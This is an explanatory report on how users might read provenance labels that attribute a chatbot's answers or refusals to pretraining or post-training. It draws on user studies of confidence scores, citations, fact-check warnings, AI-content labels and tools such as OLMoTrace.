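Seekr's interface is useful mainly for correcting training data. If a health chatbot keeps giving an outdated dose and the same training pair keeps appearing with high influence, the chatbot's maker can find the file containing that pair and correct it. The interface works only for models fine-tuned with Seekr's own service after 22 September 2025, and it searches only the customer's fine-tuning data. The starting model may already have had post-training from another company, so an empty result doesn't show whether an answer came from pretraining or from that earlier post-training. Seekr says only that the model may not have found any relevant pairs.

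When an answer contains code that matches known public code, Azure can return the address of a GitHub repository that contains it, along with the repository's licence, according to Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*. Microsoft recommends that apps show this citation to users, and a deployer may have to comply with the licence to keep Microsoft's protection against copyright claims. This doesn't depend on where the model learned the code, and the match doesn't establish that the repository was in the model's training data.

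## How people read explanations and labels on AI answers

A provenance label can be correct and still mislead the person who reads it. No study appears to have tested a label about pretraining and post-training on users. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on confidence scores, citations, fact-checkers' warnings and notices that a text is AI-generated, and it applies to provenance labels only by analogy. Still, it makes several misreadings likely:

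| What the user sees | How the user might take it | Why that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Pretraining" | The answer is neutral, factual or copied from a source | The corpus contains errors, and some developers add refusals to it |
| "Post-training" | The company censored or slanted the answer | Post-training also gave ChatGPT its goblins, which nobody wanted |
| "Post-training" | Somebody checked the answer, so it is safe | Training shapes general behaviour, and nobody reviews each answer |
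| "Post-training: 30%" | The system is 30% sure | A score like TuCo measures a share of the computation |
| No label | There is nothing to report | The service may not have computed a label |

Users could read "post-training" in two opposite ways, probably depending on the subject. The label could suggest political censorship when it appears under the news app's refusal, but under advice about a medicine it could suggest that doctors had approved the answer.

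### What users believe they already know

Many users think a chatbot's answer already shows where it came from. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Nine of them thought its replies showed somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers. Step-by-step working persuaded some of them and citations persuaded others. One participant took a citation to imply "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected the idea that the replies showed how ChatGPT had reached its answers.

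Sixteen people can't represent the public, but the belief would create a problem for provenance labels. The news app's refusal message already gave "unsafe content" in the article as the reason. If the label underneath read "the base model would probably have declined as well", users would have two explanations for the same refusal and no way to tell how they were related.

Users also seem to overestimate how well they can judge an answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least monthly. About 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy of a chatbot's answers, though only 45% were quite or extremely confident.

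Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested that ability. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The table shows how well the estimates separated correct answers from wrong ones, as an AUC (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect):

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
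|---|---|---|---|
| The model's internal probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People who read the explanation | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The participants did little better than chance, although the models' internal probabilities contained useful information that the explanations did not convey. The models are old, and most participants had no expertise in the subjects. Newer work suggests that the internal signal is still far from perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that results for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 on the same scale.

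In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a reason to keep a provenance label short, since a paragraph about training could make the answer above it seem more reliable.

### Explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. Some of Theta's replies included an explanation, some included three links to sources, some had both and some had neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

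| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

When shown only Theta's answer, people agreed with it more often if it was wrong, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of that reduction.

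A provenance label would probably affect readers more like an explanation does, because it gives an account of the answer but usually nothing they can check. A label such as "post-training mainly accounts for this" might therefore make people slightly more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it is right.

A service could make the label more like a source by letting users open the base model's answer to the same request. That might work for the news app's article, but not for a request about nerve agents, where the base model might give the instructions that the finished model withheld. Many people wouldn't open it anyway. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click them. Some of that difference may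 be due to the kind of person who clicks rather than to the clicking itself.

People were also more careful when explanations contradicted themselves, as three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap. Still, the result supports a label showing how often the model refuses when asked again. A user who learns that the model summarises the same article in one attempt out of ten has a reason to doubt that the refusal reflects a considered judgement of the article.

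### Citations that nobody checks

If sources help mainly when people read them, an irrelevant citation could make people trust an answer more than they should. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to web pages relevant to the answer, while others saw pages that the system had found for earlier participants' questions.

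Citations increased trust, and one citation increased it as much as five did. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, but participants trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with relevant ones. When participants had checked a random citation by hovering over it, their average rating was 7.55, no higher than the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

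Participants checked the citations in fewer than 10% of the answers that had them. An irrelevant citation may increase trust in an answer only until someone checks it. Users can't check a provenance label in the same way, so a wrong one could influence them for much longer.

### Answers without a label

A label also affects how people see the items that don't have one. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) showed this with warnings on false news headlines. If fact-checkers mark some false headlines, readers may assume that unmarked headlines have been verified.

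Some of this inference is reasonable. Suppose a reader thinks a headline has probability *p* of being true, and that fact-checkers have examined a share *c* of all headlines. If they never make mistakes and mark only the false ones, then

P(true | no warning) = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]

This is higher than *p* whenever the fact-checkers have examined anything. The same arithmetic applies to refusals. Suppose post-training is the main cause of 60% of a service's refusals, and the service examines half of all refusals and labels only those it finds have that main cause. The chance that an unlabelled refusal has some other main cause is then 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 57%, compared with 40% for all refusals. A user who assumed that the service had examined every refusal would put the chance at 100%.

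Pennycook and colleagues tested warnings on false headlines in two experiments. In the first, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of headlines, and one group saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false ones. The warning lowered a headline's rating by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while ratings of headlines without a warning rose by about 0.01. Of the participants who answered a question about unmarked headlines, 21.5% thought that somebody had checked and verified them.

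The second experiment used a more conspicuous mark, the word "FALSE" in red, and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing:

| False headlines | Share that people would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| No marks on any headline | 29.8% |
| Marked "FALSE" | 16.1% |
| Unmarked, among others marked "FALSE" | 36.2% |

The researchers had told this group that an unmarked headline might be unchecked. The effect appeared anyway, as the formula predicts, because a missing warning is still weak evidence that a headline is true. When the researchers also marked some true headlines "TRUE", the effect disappeared, and people became slightly less willing to share the unmarked headlines than if there had been no marks.

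Provenance labels would need a similar remedy. If, to save money, a service computed them only for refusals, most answers would have no label, and users might conclude that post-training had no part in those answers. The service should be able to prevent most of this misunderstanding by labelling every refusal it checks, whatever the result, and marking all other answers "not checked". Users of existing chat apps may likewise assume that no filter was involved when they see no notice.

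### Labels on AI-generated content

Experiments suggest that labelling a text as AI-written can change how accurate it seems without changing much else. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), half of a representative sample of British adults saw an article labelled as AI-generated. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy. The researchers told some that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human policy expert did, and gave the rest no author. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups.

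A user who distrusts an answer labelled "post-training" might still act on it. Someone deciding whether to introduce provenance labels should therefore measure both what people think of the answer and what they do next, such as rewording the request or consulting another source.

Small differences in a label's wording can change what readers infer about intent. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which people correctly connected "AI Generated" with AI content but took "Manipulated" to mean that somebody wanted to mislead them. "Trained refusal" may have a similar problem because it suggests that Apple decided to refuse this kind of story, whereas "post-training" leaves that open, at least for readers who know the term.

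People may also apply a label to more text than it covers. In another study described in the same review, labels reduced trust even in true headlines, because participants thought AI had written the whole text. If a "post-training" label appeared under the earlier reply about a medicine, users would probably apply it to the dose as well as the advice to see a doctor. This is another reason to label sentences separately.

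How people read a label also depends on the items around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read human-written Airbnb profiles, some of which the researchers attributed to AI. The attribution reduced trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. If the same holds for labels on AI answers, a "post-training" label would mean little to users who saw it on every refusal and much more to those who also saw refusals labelled "pretraining". A test that shows each participant only one answer could miss this effect.

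### OLMoTrace as a fact-checker

Professionals can also misread explanation tools, as some have with OLMoTrace, Ai2's phrase-matching tool. HKUST Library recommends it to researchers and librarians for fact-checking, and gives the example of a sentence about Lady Gaga's career that the tool traces to "trusted sources in the training data". The library also suggests that passages without a match may be hallucinations, and considers the tool suitable for audits in healthcare and finance.

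Whether a sentence matches text on the web doesn't reliably show whether it is true. Many false sentences appear there word for word, and a true statement in new words has no match. In the library's example of a hallucination, the tool exposed the OLMo model's false cutoff date by finding a match.

The Decoder likewise told its readers that they could determine whether an answer came from memorised knowledge, creative combination or "pure hallucination". A match can't show which, because a model can reproduce a familiar phrase inside a false statement. For example, when Willison asked for his biography, the model wrongly claimed that he had co-founded a company called co:here and worked at Anthropic. The panel beside the answer highlighted the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", which matched a page about another man. A reader who didn't know Willison might have taken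 the highlights as support for the biography.

The creators' paper includes a warning against treating matches as evidence, but the library's guide, which credits its list of uses to Ai2's own blog, leaves it out. A similar caveat about provenance labels would do little good in a technical report, so it would have to be in the label itself, in words such as "this does not show whether the answer is true".

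### Who wants to know about training

It isn't clear that ordinary users want this information. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, interviewed ten people who worked with machine-learning systems in fields such as health and recruitment. None had heard of training-data attribution. Those who built systems saw the training data as their main way to fix errors, but those who only used them generally had little interest in the data or no time to look into it. They worried more about when to trust the system and whether they were using it properly.

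The researchers then asked 31 developers to investigate a mistake by a bird classifier and another by a credit-scoring system. The developers could view between one and ten relevant training examples, and clearly preferred ten. This favours labels that describe a kind of training data over labels that point to a single document. The developers had no clear favourite among the ways of measuring an example's relevance, such as the effect of removing it or changing its category. Their choices depended on their own theories of what had gone wrong.

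A developer who starts debugging with a theory might read an ambiguous label as confirmation of it. If the maker of the news app already suspected that Apple's training was the cause, it could take "post-training" as proof and never test its own instructions. A label for deployers should therefore also indicate whether anyone has varied the instructions.

Both samples were small, and most participants didn't work with chatbots, so the results are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users. But they do suggest offering provenance labels to deployers first.

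### A percentage, a category or a sentence

The best evidence on how to word a label comes from a second study by Warren and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta at the time. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right for some people and wrong for others. Below it, participants saw one of the following:

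- a category, "high" or "low" confidence
- the same category in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- source icons, with a phrase about confidence in the answer, such as "Plant experts agree"
- nothing

Participants' initial trust was highest when they saw the category and lowest when they saw the percentage, but the difference was tiny. If trust ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the category would give a higher rating than one who saw the percentage about 54% of the time. No format differed significantly from showing nothing. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the format no longer significantly affected trust, and correctness mattered far more.

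The researchers paired both high and low confidence with right and wrong answers, so the indicators contained no information about correctness, and greater trust isn't necessarily better here. The experiment shows how the formats affected people's impressions, but not whether an accurate indicator would have helped them. Source icons with a phrase scored highest on a more relevant question, whether people had enough information to evaluate the answer. But their score of 3.50 out of 5 was significantly higher than only that of the bubble format, which scored 3.34.

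In Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight users, most preferred a percentage because it seemed exact, but they didn't agree on what it meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already verified the answer. Several switched between meanings during a single interview. A label like "30% tuning contribution" will presumably cause more confusion, since confidence is a more familiar idea.

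Short verbal statements have better support. In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, people were less confident in an answer when its explanation began with "I am not sure", and "I am somewhat sure" had a weaker effect. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although their own answers to the questions didn't become more accurate. A new experiment with matched wording would be stronger evidence than a selection from existing ratings.

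For the news app, suppose again that the finished model refuses the article in nine of ten attempts and the base model, prompted as an assistant, in three. A developer could put this to users in at least three ways:

| Wording | Likely misreading | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "Post-training: 70%" | The system is 70% sure that the article is unsafe | It is compact and looks precise |
| "Trained refusal" | Apple censors stories about the Federal Reserve | Users can read it at a glance, and software can sort by it |
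| "Before Apple trained this model as an assistant, it would usually have summarised this article. This is not a judgement of the article's accuracy." | Apple wanted the model to refuse this article | It gives the comparison and rules out one mistake |

The sentence seems the best choice for users because it avoids technical terms and numbers they would have to interpret. However, it still hints at intent. Apple could add to the label that it hadn't meant the model to refuse such articles, if it knew that to be true. The percentage is the worst choice, since even a user who understood it couldn't do much with it. A category would suit the app's maker if it came as a machine-readable field, along with both refusal rates and the prompt used for the base model.

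A developer could test this ranking fairly cheaply by showing the refusal to four groups, one for each wording and one with no label, then asking people what the label or its absence meant and what they would do next. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop in a given misreading from 30% of people to 20%, the test would need about 300 people per group, or 1,200 in total. That is less than a quarter of the number in Warren and colleagues' experiment.
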